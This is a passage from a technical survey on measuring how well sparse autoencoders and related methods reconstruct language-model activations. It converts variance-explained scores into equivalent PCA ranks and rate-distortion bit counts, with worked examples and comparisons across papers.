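**Whitening** rescales every principal component to the same variance before training. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, compared 40 SAE configurations with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For the TopK SAEs, whitening raised the average accuracy of classifiers that use a single dictionary direction from 75.4% to 80.9%, but lowered FVE from 0.837 to 0.794. They warn that whitening gives equal importance to directions that may be mostly noise.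 The same concern applies to a score computed on whitened activations, because that score would be a plain average over hundreds or thousands of components.

On Qwen, whitening and bypass give nearly identical content error and loss, probably because the whitening was only partial. To keep the calculation stable, Delisle and Tan added a constant to each component's variance before rescaling. The constant was a ten-thousandth of the first component's variance but about 300 times the average variance of Qwen's other components. This shrank the first component greatly but left most of the others in nearly their original proportions. Whitening also made the total error 2.4 times as large as the standard SAE's, so anyone comparing the methods by FVE would have rejected one of the two best in the table.

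### The work that the first component does

The main objection to content FVE is that it leaves out something the model needs. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive entries in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Delisle and Tan replaced the first component with its average value, and the loss rose from 2.6 to 4.6 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.6 to 8.4 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Doing the same to a random direction had almost no effect. A reconstruction could therefore lose the first component and make the model's predictions much worse without lowering its content FVE.

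One reply is that the component is important but carries little information about the text. Setting the massive entries in LLaMA2-7B to their average values, instead of zero, left accuracy unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2, replacing the first component with its average at the same token position had almost no effect on the loss. In these two models, a method could predict the component from the token's position alone. Removing the component from Qwen's activations left the accuracy of topic, sentiment and emotion classifiers at about 86%.

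That reply doesn't hold for every model. In Qwen, replacing the component with its average for the position still gave a loss of 4.4, so the component must also depend on the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear predictor of next-token surprise explained 55% of the variation when it used the full activation and 19% without the first component. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) similarly argues that dictionary directions active on a large share of tokens have functional roles in the model and are not just training noise. "Content variance" therefore leaves out some of what the model uses.

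Researchers can avoid choosing by reporting w and the unexplained fractions for the first component and for the content. Readers can calculate the overall FVE from these three numbers and see a failure in either part.

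## Converting the score into an equivalent number of principal components

The equivalent rank of a method is the smallest number of principal components whose FVE is at least as high as the method's. It depends on how the variance is spread across components. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, an FVE of 0.7 could correspond to one component if the first explains at least 70% of the variance, or to 2,868 if all components explain equal amounts.

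### The procedure

Principal component analysis (PCA) can serve as a compression method in its own right. It stores an activation's coordinates along the first k components and replaces all the other coordinates with their averages. On the four points, method A is PCA with k = 1. PCA reproduces the stored components exactly and loses the rest, so its FVE is simply the share of the variance that the first k components hold:

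S_k = (λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where d is the length of the activation. The conversion takes four steps.

1. Collect activations that the method did not train on, from the same layer as the score, with the same scaling and the same tokens left out.
2. Subtract their mean and compute the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table of the average products of each pair of entries.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of this matrix, which are the variances along the principal components, and sort them from largest to smallest.
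4. Add them up from the top until S_k reaches the method's FVE. That k is the equivalent rank.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses the same count with a threshold close to 1, such as 98% of the variance, to measure how many dimensions a model effectively uses. The equivalent rank replaces the fixed threshold with the score of the method under study.

Rounding up to a whole number can hide a lot when one component is very large. On the four points, method A (FVE 0.9) and method B (FVE 0.1) both have an equivalent rank of 1, because even B's score needs more than zero components. Interpolating helps here:

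k − 1 + (FVE − S_{k−1}) / (S_k − S_{k−1})

This gives 1 for A and 0.11 for B.

The conversion starts from an FVE computed from the reconstruction error, not from a sum of the variance along each direction that an SAE uses. *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* (Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis, 2015) points out that such a sum only makes sense for directions that are perpendicular and uncorrelated. An SAE's directions are neither, so the sum would count some variance twice, a problem the reconstruction error does not have.

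### What the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees

PCA is a natural point of comparison because no linear code of the same size has a lower squared error. A linear code of size k uses one linear map to compute k numbers from the activation and another to rebuild the activation from them. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis derive PCA's optimality from the Eckart–Young theorem, which gives the best approximation of a given rank to any table of data.

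Every reconstruction from a linear code of size k lies in one fixed k-dimensional subspace, such as a line for k = 1 or a plane for k = 2. The point in that subspace closest to an activation is the activation's perpendicular projection. The best code therefore uses the subspace that leaves the least variance outside it, which is the one spanned by the k largest principal components.

The limit applies to any method whose reconstructions stay within a fixed k-dimensional subspace, even if its encoder is nonlinear. So if a method's equivalent rank is 284, its reconstructions must vary in at least 284 dimensions, because reconstructions confined to 283 dimensions could not have scored so high. This is true of both SAEs and NLAs, provided that the score and the spectrum come from the same activations.

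The theorem does not show that a code needs 284 numbers per token to get the same score. A nonlinear decoder can unpack several numbers from one. For instance, alternating the digits of 0.123 and 0.456 stores both in the single number 0.142536. A real number has no fixed information content, so a count of components does not measure how much information a code carries.

Like the FVE it comes from, the equivalent rank also doesn't identify which components a method captures.

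### The same score on three spectra

Suppose that activations have 4,096 entries, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the variance of the i-th principal component is proportional to 1/i, so the second component has half the variance of the first and the third has one third. The first component accounts for 11% of the total variance, and the first hundred account for 58%.

This running example is invented, but it is plausible once any dominant component is excluded. The 64 components after the first leave 52% of the content variance unexplained, within the 34 to 74% range that Delisle and Tan measured on real models.

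The table compares it with a flat spectrum, where every component has the same variance, and with a spectrum that has 97% of the variance on the first component and the rest falling off as 1/i.

| FVE | Rank, 1/i spectrum | Rank, flat spectrum | Rank, 97% on first component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 117 | 2,458 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 284 | 2,868 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 692 | 3,277 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1,683 | 3,687 | 1 |
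| 0.995 | 3,918 | 4,076 | 931 |

In the 1/i column, each extra 0.1 of FVE multiplies the rank k by about 2.4. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k is close to ln k + 0.577, so the share S_k grows with the logarithm of k, and k grows exponentially with the score. Raising the score from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 167 components, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 991.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 for their NLAs after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. On the 1/i spectrum, the first range would be equivalent to 8 to 20 principal components and the second to 117 to 692. Reinforcement learning would then roughly double the score but multiply the number of components by more than ten. These figures are illustrative, since the real spectra of those activations could be steeper or flatter.

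With a flat spectrum, the conversion adds no information, because the rank is the FVE times 4,096. Some real data has a nearly flat spectrum. *Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* (2026) applies PCA to one-second recordings from individual neurons, divided into 1,000 time steps each. Explaining 50%, 90% and 99% of the variance takes 465, 879 and 987 components, compared with 500, 900 and 990 for a perfectly flat spectrum.

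In the last column, one component dominates, so the rank is nearly useless over most of the FVE range and then extremely sensitive. Every score up to 0.97 converts to one component, although a method with an FVE of 0.7 does worse than that component, which alone would score 0.97. The next 0.025 of FVE adds 930 components. For activations like these, it is better to remove the first component and compare the content FVE with the spectrum of what remains, which gives 930 components for a content FVE of 0.83.

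### What else moves the count

Small changes in an FVE cause large changes in rank. On the 1/i spectrum, adding 0.01 to the FVE raises the rank by about 9%. Heimersheim's correction of an FVE from 0.8044 to 0.7197 would cut the rank from 719 to 339. Converting an FVE with an unclear definition is therefore even riskier than comparing it with other FVEs.

The equivalent number of components depends on the layer because the spectrum changes with depth. In Pythia-160M, the first component's share of the variance rises steeply over three consecutive layers, so reaching a score of 0.7 takes at least four components at the first of these layers but only one at the last. Scaling and token selection also change the number. In Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the first position nearly eliminates the dominant component, which raises the number needed to reach 0.7 from one to at least 20.

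The equivalent number of components also depends on the model's width. If the variance of the i-th component is proportional to 1/i at every width, a score of 0.7 is equivalent to 88 components in activations of 768 numbers, 284 in activations of 4,096 and 462 in activations of 8,192. As a share of the width, these counts still differ, at 11%, 7% and 6%. Anyone comparing models of different sizes should therefore report both the count and the width.

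A sample that is too small makes the rank too low. PCA fits its components to the sample, so it overestimates the variance along the largest ones. For example, a sample of 1,000 activations has variance along at most 999 components. If the true spectrum were flat across 4,096 components, a score of 0.7 would convert to at most 700 components instead of 2,868.

The remedy is to use many more activations than dimensions, fit the components on one set and measure PCA's FVE on another. For example, Heimersheim's code fits PCA on 100,000 activations from Pythia-70M, which have 512 dimensions, and scores it on a separate 100,000. Delisle and Tan fitted PCA on a million activations per model.

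A PCA baseline in a benchmark doesn't necessarily provide an equivalent rank. Karvonen and colleagues include PCA in every SAEBench chart and fit it on 200 million activations, but they keep all the components, so the reconstruction is perfect and the L0 is about equal to the width of the model. Finding an equivalent rank requires the scores for PCA with fewer components.

### Codes that use different directions for each token

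An SAE can score higher than PCA with the same number of directions per token, because it can choose different directions for each token, while PCA uses the same k directions for all of them. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular directions and each activation lies along one of them, with all 100 equally common and equally variable. An SAE with one active direction per token could reconstruct everything and score 1. PCA would need 70 components to score 0.7 and all 100 to score 1. The SAE's equivalent rank of 100 describes the space its reconstructions cover across all tokens, while its L0 of 1 describes the code for a single token.

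*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami et al., 2025) describes this geometry more generally. An SAE divides the space of activations into regions, one for each set of directions that can be active together. Within a region, the reconstruction is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. The Eckart–Young limit therefore applies within each region but not across regions, since each has its own subspace.

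They also prove that, for any division into regions, the best code of this general type subtracts each region's average and then applies PCA separately within the region. This combines clustering with local PCA, and an SAE can't be more accurate than the best such combination. In a small test with 100 points in three clusters on a plane, the SAE's error was lower than with clustering alone but higher than with clustering plus one local component per cluster.

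SAEs give up this accuracy for interpretability. With local PCA, the first number in the encoding would mean something different in every region, whereas an SAE direction keeps its meaning wherever it is active. Heimersheim's code includes a simpler hybrid that stores up to 500 ordinary principal components, then adds one direction from a dictionary of several thousand to approximate the remainder.

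Adaptive PCA is a fairer match for an SAE. It computes all d principal components once, then keeps the K coordinates with the largest squares for each token. Suppose a token's coordinates along four components are 5, 1, 4 and 0.5. Ordinary PCA with two components keeps 5 and 1, for a squared error of 16 + 0.25 = 16.25. Adaptive PCA keeps 5 and 4, for a squared error of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. No other two components would give a smaller error, because the components are perpendicular and dropping a coordinate therefore adds its square to the error.

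Adaptive PCA works like a TopK SAE whose dictionary consists of the principal components, except that its weights can be negative. It gives a second equivalent count, the smallest K at which adaptive PCA matches the method's FVE. The spectrum alone isn't enough to compute this count, which also depends on how the coordinates vary from token to token.

If the coordinates in the running example are independent and normally distributed, adaptive PCA needs about 137 components per token for an FVE of 0.7, compared with 284 for ordinary PCA. On the flat spectrum, it needs about 950 instead of 2,868. Choosing directions separately for each token reduces the number needed even though these activations are noise with a given spectrum and contain no concepts for a dictionary to find. An SAE that beats ordinary PCA at the same count may therefore have found no structure.

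In the running example, an SAE with 64 active directions and an FVE of 0.7 would beat ordinary PCA with 64 components, which scores 0.53. Adaptive PCA with 64 components would score about 0.62, so the freedom to choose which directions to use would account for about half of the SAE's advantage. Delisle and Tan's results imply that, on real activations from nine models, adaptive PCA closes 23% to 57% of the gap between PCA with 64 fixed components and an SAE.

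The rest of the gap comes from the SAE's dictionary, which is larger than the set of principal components and adapted to the data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) tested how much learning the dictionary matters. The paper used two sets of vectors, AlphaEarth and Tessera, that summarize a year of satellite images for small squares of land. The control was an SAE whose dictionary of 1,024 random directions stayed frozen while the encoder was trained.

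| Method, with 16 numbers per vector | FVE on AlphaEarth | FVE on Tessera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 16 principal components | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| SAE with random dictionary | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| SAE with learned dictionary | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Choosing among random directions was slightly better than PCA, but most of the improvement came from learning the directions. The frozen random dictionary is large but unrelated to the data, while adaptive PCA has a small dictionary that fits the data's overall shape. An SAE that clearly beats both has learned more than the data's spectrum.

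Two methods with similar reconstruction quality may not be interchangeable. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tries to predict when an image classifier will be wrong from the part of each internal vector that a compression method fails to reconstruct. It compares an SAE with PCA at K = 256, a setting it calls reconstruction-matched, where PCA leaves 27.8% of the variance unexplained. PCA's errors predict failures better, with an AUROC of 0.766 against 0.726 for the SAE's. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance.) The paper's explanation is that PCA's errors always lie in the same subspace, while the SAE's lie in a different one for each input, which makes them harder to compare.

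### Converting scores for NLAs and transcoders

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent rank for an NLA, and the same may be true of transcoders. Calculating one for an NLA would take little compute compared with training. Anyone can collect activations from the models with openly released NLAs, scale them to unit length and compute the spectrum. The result would show how many dimensions the reconstructions must cover, but not that the text contains that many separate facts, because the reconstructor is a language model and a single word can change its output along many components.

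Adaptive PCA is a less natural baseline for an NLA than for an SAE, because an NLA has no count of active directions to match. The ordinary equivalent rank is easier to interpret for an NLA.

For a transcoder, the spectrum must come from the MLP's output. This gives PCA an unfair advantage because it computes its k numbers from that output, whereas a transcoder receives only the MLP's input. Reduced-rank regression is a fairer linear baseline because it finds the best linear prediction of the output using only k linear combinations of the input.

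Reduced-rank regression may not match a transcoder at any k, because an MLP isn't linear and even the best unrestricted linear prediction leaves some variance unexplained. In that case the transcoder has no equivalent rank, which shows that it explains more variance than any linear prediction can. For transcoders with a skip connection, comparing against the unrestricted linear prediction also helps show how much the sparse code adds.

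### Rescaling by a floor or a ceiling

Some researchers use a simpler correction and compare a score with what a weak or strong reference achieves. The general form is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

so that the floor becomes 0 and the ceiling becomes 1. FVE already has this form, with the mean activation as its floor and a perfect copy as its ceiling. Other choices control for other things.

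**Reference-normalized FVE** controls for how hard the target is to predict. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train SAEs on the average activation over a stretch of text. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs that average, while another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average for a neighboring stretch. Cross-Chunk's task is harder, so the raw scores aren't comparable. The researchers divide each SAE's FVE by the FVE of a reference with the same inputs and targets. For Cross-Chunk, the reference is a dense network of width 1,024. If the SAE scored 0.45 and the reference 0.5, the normalized score would be 90%.

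For ordinary reconstruction, the reference copies its input, so it scores 1 and dividing by its score changes nothing. Mean-Chunk's normalized score of 93.8% is therefore its plain FVE. For prediction tasks, the normalized score depends on how good the reference network is. A stronger reference network would lower the SAE's normalized score, and a weak one could push it above 100%.

**The share of a dedicated SAE's score** controls for the model and layer, so it isolates the effect of a design choice. Ognev and colleagues report a share of 96.6% for SharedSAE, with individual models ranging from 94.6% on Gemma-3 to 98.4% on Llama-3.2. A ratio of two high scores compresses differences in unexplained variance. The shares for these two models differ by only 3.8 percentage points, but the shared dictionary leaves 36% more variance unexplained than the dedicated SAE on Gemma-3 and only 7% more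 on Llama-3.2. On the running example's spectrum, the average scores of 0.803 for the shared dictionary and 0.831 for the dedicated SAEs would be equivalent to 710 and 911 components, so the shared dictionary would keep 97% of the score but 78% of the components.

**Floor-normalized cosine** controls for the direction that all activations share. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, computes

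r = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

where cos is the cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction, and the floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together. Subtracting the floor removes the head start that the shared direction gives even to mismatched pairs. A released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B gets an r of 0.84.

That number is not an FVE of 0.84. If the activations and reconstructions all have length 1 and the same average, the floor equals m², the squared length of the average activation. Combining this with the earlier formula for unit-length vectors gives

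FVE = 2r − 1

Under those conditions, an r of 0.84 corresponds to an FVE of 0.68. The two measures agree only at perfect reconstruction. An r of 0.5 corresponds to an FVE of 0, so a reader who mistook r for the FVE would think that a method no better than predicting the mean explained half the variance.

None of these three corrections uses the full variance spectrum. Suppose the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance, a dedicated SAE scores 0.995, and a shared one scores 0.97. The shared SAE keeps 97.5% of the dedicated SAE's score, but its equivalent rank is 1, compared with 931 for the dedicated SAE. A ratio is enough to show which method has the lower error on the same activations, but judging how much of the activations' variety either one reproduces requires the spectrum.

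## Converting the score into bits

An equivalent rank measures how many numbers a linear code has to send, while bits also account for how precisely it has to send them. Bits put different kinds of code on one scale too, because an SAE's weights, a cluster label and an NLA's paragraph all reduce a reader's uncertainty about the activation by some number of bits. From an FVE and a variance spectrum, we can calculate how many bits would suffice to reach that FVE, but not how many a method uses or needs.

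### Mutual information and the rate-distortion function

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂ is the average number of bits that one reveals about the other:

I(x; x̂) = average of log₂ [ p(x, x̂) / ( p(x) · p(x̂) ) ]

The numerator is the probability of seeing the two values together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. In the four-point example, method A returns only left or right. Each pair that occurs has probability 1/4, compared with 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 if the values were independent, so the ratio is 2 and the mutual information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Method B also transmits 1 bit, although its FVE is 0.1 and A's is 0.9.

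The rate-distortion function is the smallest mutual information that any method can have at a given mean squared error D:

R(D) = minimum of I(x; x̂) over all methods with mean ‖x − x̂‖² ≤ D

The error is D = (1 − FVE) × total variance, where FVE is the variance-explained score. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) starts from Claude Shannon's definition of the rate-distortion function R(D). It describes a sender who transmits a code for each activation to a receiver who already has the decoder, so the decoder's size doesn't count toward the bits. Shannon proved that codes can get as close as desired to R(D) bits per activation if they encode many activations together. Encoding them one at a time usually takes somewhat more bits.

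### Reverse water-filling

R(D) has no simple formula for most data, but it does for data with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. For a single Gaussian number with variance λ, and an allowed error D smaller than λ,

R(D) = ½ log₂(λ / D)

The number of bits needed comes from comparing the uncertainty before and after the message. A Gaussian with variance v has an uncertainty, or differential entropy, of ½ log₂(2πe·v), the most of any distribution with that variance. Before the message, the variance is λ. Afterwards, the mean squared error is at most D, so the remaining uncertainty is at most ½ log₂(2πe·D). The message must therefore carry at least the difference, ½ log₂(λ/D) bits, and a suitable Gaussian error achieves this minimum. Each additional bit cuts the mean squared error to a quarter. If D is at least λ, no message is needed, because the receiver can guess the mean.

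With several components, the question is how to divide the allowed error among them. The principal components of Gaussian data are independent, so their bits add up. Reducing a component's squared error from Dᵢ by a tiny amount ε takes ε/(2 ln 2 · Dᵢ) bits, which depends on its current error but not on its variance. If two components had different errors, it would therefore save bits to describe the more accurate one less precisely and the less accurate one more precisely. The best code gives every component it sends the same error θ, and it omits any component whose variance is already below θ:

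D = sum of min(λᵢ, θ) over all components

R(D) = sum of ½ log₂(λᵢ / θ) over the components with λᵢ > θ

Reverse water-filling treats θ as a horizontal water line on the bar chart of the variance spectrum. The part of each bar under water is error, and only bars that rise above the water need any bits. The line starts at zero and rises until the underwater parts add up to D. R(D) is then the total number of bits for the bars that still stick out.

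For the 1/i spectrum with 4,096 components and a first variance of 1, the total variance is 8.895, so an FVE of 0.7 allows an error of 2.669. The line is then at 1/772. The first 772 components each have an error of 1/772, for a total of 1, and the other 3,324 components contribute their whole variance, for a total of 1.669. The first component gets ½ log₂ 772, or 4.8 bits, the hundredth gets 1.5 bits, and the 772nd gets essentially none. All the components together get about 554 bits.

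| FVE | Equivalent rank, 1/i spectrum | Bits, 1/i spectrum | Bits, flat spectrum | Bits, 97% on first component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 117 | 226 | 2,707 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 284 | 554 | 3,557 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 692 | 1,352 | 4,755 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1,683 | 3,297 | 6,803 | 1.9 |
| 0.995 | 3,918 | 12,148 | 15,655 | 1,830 |

On the 1/i spectrum, PCA reaches a score of 0.7 by sending 284 components exactly, while the water-filling code sends 772 with some error. The number of components above the water level is about e (2.72) times the equivalent rank, as long as the water level stays above the last component's variance. The number of bits is then about e/(2 ln 2), or 1.96, times the equivalent rank. So for scores up to about 0.9 on this spectrum, converting to bits does little more than double the equivalent rank. The ratio depends on the spectrum. On the flat spectrum, a score of 0.7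 takes about 3,560 bits, or 1.24 per equivalent component.

If the activations behind the NLA scores had a 1/i spectrum, the FVEs of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start would convert to 14 to 36 bits, and the final FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8 would convert to 226 to 1,352 bits. If one component instead held 97% of the variance, every score in both ranges would convert to less than 2 bits.

*Principal Bit Analysis* (Bhadane, Wagner and Acharya, 2021) shows why both conversions use principal components. It studies linear codes that round each number before sending it. If the budget limits how many numbers a code can send, rotating the principal components within their subspace does not change the error. If the budget limits bits, the best code must use the principal components themselves, provided their variances all differ, and round each to its own precision. Classical water-filling is a special case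 of this problem. A compressor based on this idea had lower error than existing linear compressors that also use a fixed number of bits per vector.

### Which way the bound runs

Real activations aren't Gaussian. Among all distributions with the same covariance, the Gaussian takes the most bits to encode at any given level of error. The 554 bits are therefore an upper bound on what an optimal code needs, and an explanation with an FVE of 0.7 could carry fewer.

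We can see why by applying the best recipe for Gaussian data to other data with the same covariance. The recipe shrinks each component by a fixed factor and adds Gaussian noise. The squared error depends only on variances, so it stays the same. The mutual information is the entropy of the output minus the entropy of the noise. For a given covariance, the output has the most entropy when it is Gaussian, so the mutual information for other data is the same or lower. A recipe designed for that data could lower it further.

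The gap can be large. The four points have variances of 9 and 1. For Gaussian data with those variances, an FVE of 0.9 requires 2.6 bits. But Method A reaches the same FVE on the four points with 1 bit, and 2 bits identify each point exactly.

Outlier tokens are a more realistic case. In the earlier example, 1% of tokens lie at a distance of 50 from the rest, and saying which group a token belongs to explains 96% of the variance. Because the answer is nearly always the same, it carries only 0.08 bits on average. The Gaussian formula gives about 2 bits even for an FVE of 0.9 if the remaining variance is spread thinly. Rarer and more distant outliers would lower the true number of bits further. Any covariance is compatible with a code that averages almost zero bits.

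A third example uses the model itself. An activation is a fixed function of the text up to that token, so anyone with the text and a copy of the model can recompute it exactly. In passages of 128 tokens, an average position has about 64 tokens to send. Delisle and Tan measured a loss of 2.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, or about 3.75 bits per token if the loss is in the usual natural-log units. A compressor using the model's own predictions could therefore send the text in roughly 240 bits, or somewhat more because early tokens are harder to predict. The receiver could then reconstruct the activation with an FVE of 1, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 554 bits for an FVE of 0.7 on a spectrum of the same width. This code doesn't explain what the activation represents, but it shows how loose the Gaussian bound can be.

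For a minimum, the usual tool is the Shannon lower bound:

R(D) ≥ h(x) − (d/2) log₂(2πe · D/d)

Here h(x) is the differential entropy of the activations and d is their length. As with a single Gaussian number, the message must supply at least the difference between the uncertainty before it and the most that can remain after it. The covariance gives only a maximum for h(x), which is the Gaussian value. The actual h(x) falls towards minus infinity as the activations gather into tight clusters or onto a thin surface, and the bound then becomes negative and excludes no message length. Estimating h(x) would require a good model of the probability density in thousands of dimensions, and any error in the estimate would change the bound by the same number of bits.

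The Gaussian figure is still a useful benchmark, because a method that reaches a given score with fewer bits than that must be using some regularity in the activations beyond their covariance.

### Clustering as a code

Clustering is the simplest code that can use far fewer bits than the Gaussian figure. The K-means algorithm chooses a fixed set of points, called centroids, and replaces each activation with the nearest one. With 16,384 centroids, identifying the nearest one takes 14 bits because 2¹⁴ = 16,384, or fewer on average if some clusters are more common than others.

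Heimersheim fitted centroids to a million activations from each of two layers of Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 entries. The table shows his corrected scores for this method and for his hybrid method, which clusters what remains after subtracting the principal components. The hybrid bit counts are based on an assumed 8 bits for each component and another 8 for the size of the clustered part.

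| Code | Bits per activation | FVE, layer 3 | FVE, layer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 clusters | at most 12 | 0.857 | 0.720 |
| 16,384 clusters | at most 14 | 0.874 | 0.751 |
| 20 components and 4,076 clusters | about 180 | 0.898 | 0.779 |
| 100 components and 3,996 clusters | about 820 | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| 200 components and 3,896 clusters | about 1,620 | 0.964 | 0.914 |

At layer 4, the first 12 bits explain 72% of the variance, and the next 168 explain only another 6%. Before the corrections, clustering seemed to match every SAE except those with more than 100 active directions. After the corrections, Heimersheim found it comparable to basic SAEs but worse than better designs, many of which explain more than 90% of the variance. He concluded that the result was not evidence for or against SAEs. A tentative repeat on GPT-2 had similar results, with about 87% for 3,072 clusters and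 95% for an SAE with 32 active directions.

Outliers may account for part of the clustering scores. Heimersheim's published code keeps every token position, including the first. If Pythia-70M has massive activations there, one centroid reserved for them could explain much of the variance while using less than a tenth of a bit. Clustering the activations again without the first position would show whether this happens.

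A high clustering score could also come from the covariance alone, without any real clusters in the data. Heimersheim tentatively got 70 to 85% on random Gaussian data too, but warned that he hadn't checked the code and that nobody should trust the number. His published code contains no random-data run.

On Gaussian data, no code can explain more variance with a given number of bits than the Gaussian rate-distortion formula allows. If all 512 directions had equal variance, 14 bits could explain at most 1 − 2^(−14/256), or 3.7% of the total. If the variance of the i-th direction were instead proportional to 1/i, the limit would be 39%. Scores of 70 to 85% on new random data are therefore possible only if a few directions hold most of the variance. A convincing control would use Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations. If clustering scored higher on the real activations than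 on this control, the difference would be due to structure beyond the spectrum.

The 14 bits also don't include the bits needed to store the centroids. At 8 bits per entry, 16,384 centroids of 512 entries take 67 million bits. Spread over the million activations used to fit them, that is 67 bits per activation, almost five times the size of the label. With a billion activations, it would be about 0.07 bits each, which is negligible.

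### The cost of an SAE's code

An SAE's message specifies which directions are active and their weights. Consider an SAE that uses 64 of 16,384 directions. There are about 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to choose them, so specifying the choice takes about 600 bits. At 8 bits each, the 64 weights take another 512, for a total of about 1,110 bits. If this SAE had an FVE of 0.7 on the 1/i spectrum, it would use about twice the 554 bits that the best code for Gaussian data needs, even though it uses only 64 directions and PCA needs 284 components.

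Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, introduced this way of judging SAEs. Their estimate of the description length, the number of bits needed to send the code, is

description length ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ N)

where B is the number of bits per weight and N is the number of directions in the dictionary. For the example above, this gives 64 × (8 + 14) = 1,408 bits. It is about 300 bits too high because it pays for the order of the list, and the order makes no difference when the decoder adds everything up.

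This formula gives 1,405 bits per token for a public GPT-2 SAE with 65 active directions out of 25,000 and 7 bits per weight. Sending GPT-2's 768 numbers directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is slightly unfair because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, but they understate the problem. If all 768 components had equal variance, the hardest case, 1,473 bits would be enough for an FVE of 0.93. If the first component held 97% of the variance, as it does in GPT-2's middle layer, about 2 bits would be enough. Most of the apparent compression could therefore come from accepting some error rather than from the dictionary.

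Their other extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and exactly one entry active. They say it requires 13,993 bits. That figure is the product of the 7 bits for the weight and the 1,999 bits for choosing the entry, but their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006 bits. Their conclusion still holds because 2,006 is more than 1,405, but the margin is much smaller.

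Two refinements can considerably reduce the number of bits an SAE needs. The first is to round the weights more coarsely. If the weights are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and the directions are roughly perpendicular, rounding to b bits adds a squared error of about 1/(4 · 4ᵇ) times the reconstruction's squared size. At 4 bits this is a tenth of a percent, which hardly matters when 30% of the variance is already missing. Rounding to 4 bits would reduce the total in the example from about 1,110 bits to 860.

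The second is to give common directions shorter names. If each of the 16,384 directions is active equally often, naming the active ones takes about 600 bits per token. If 1% of the directions account for half of all the activity, it takes about 450 bits. An SAE's L0 and dictionary size are the same in both cases, so the frequencies have to be measured from data.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy to compute an effective number of features, not the number of bits needed to describe an activation. It measures each direction's share of the total activity over a whole dataset and converts the entropy of those shares into the effective number. A dictionary with 1,000 equally used directions has 1,000 effective features whether each token activates one of them or fifty, although the message for a single token would be far longer with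 fifty.

### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

At a fixed reconstruction error, researchers usually prefer the SAE with the lowest L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues object that this favors larger dictionaries, up to the absurd case where each activation has its own entry and L0 is 1. Description length counteracts this because each active direction takes more bits to identify in a larger dictionary.

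They fix an acceptable error, train a range of SAEs that meet it, find the coarsest rounding of the weights that keeps the error acceptable, and choose the SAE with the shortest code. They estimate the code's length by adding up the entropy of each direction's rounded weights. They tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using about 5 bits per weight.

The shortest code came from an SAE of medium width and medium sparsity, whose directions looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. In narrower SAEs with more active directions, most of the bits encoded weights, and the directions looked like small spots. In wider SAEs with fewer active directions, most of the bits identified which directions were active, and the directions looked like whole digits copied from the data. This is encouraging, but MNIST is far simpler than a language model's activations, and the authors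 themselves judged strokes to be the more meaningful parts.

Description length also gives a rule for when a dictionary should split a concept into more specific ones. Suppose concepts A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. The dictionary can have one direction for each concept, or three directions for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-direction version always has a lower L0, because at most one of its directions is active on any token.

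| How often A and B occur together | L0, two directions | L0, three directions | Bits, two directions | Bits, three directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of tokens (unrelated) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens (closely related) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

If the concepts are unrelated, splitting lowers L0 slightly but makes the code longer. If they usually occur together, giving the combination its own entry makes the code shorter. By a similar calculation, a hierarchical code that sends "animal" first, and "bird" or "not bird" only when there is an animal, is always shorter than one with separate entries for birds and for other animals, even though its L0 is higher.

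A person may not be able to read the shortest code. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore restrict the comparison to codes whose parts can be understood separately and then added together. A standard SAE decoder meets this condition, but an NLA's reconstructor doesn't, because each word's effect depends on the others. A difference in bits between an SAE and an NLA may partly reflect this restriction.

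Mencattini and colleagues reach a related conclusion. They call an SAE monosemantic if each of its directions matches a single concept, and polysemantic if its directions mix several. They prove that if an SAE is already as efficient as possible, a more monosemantic one needs at least as many active directions to reach the same error, and has at least as much error at the same L0. Under simplifying assumptions, they also show that when the most accurate SAE at a given L0 is polysemantic, making it more monosemantic must increase the error or the number of active directions.

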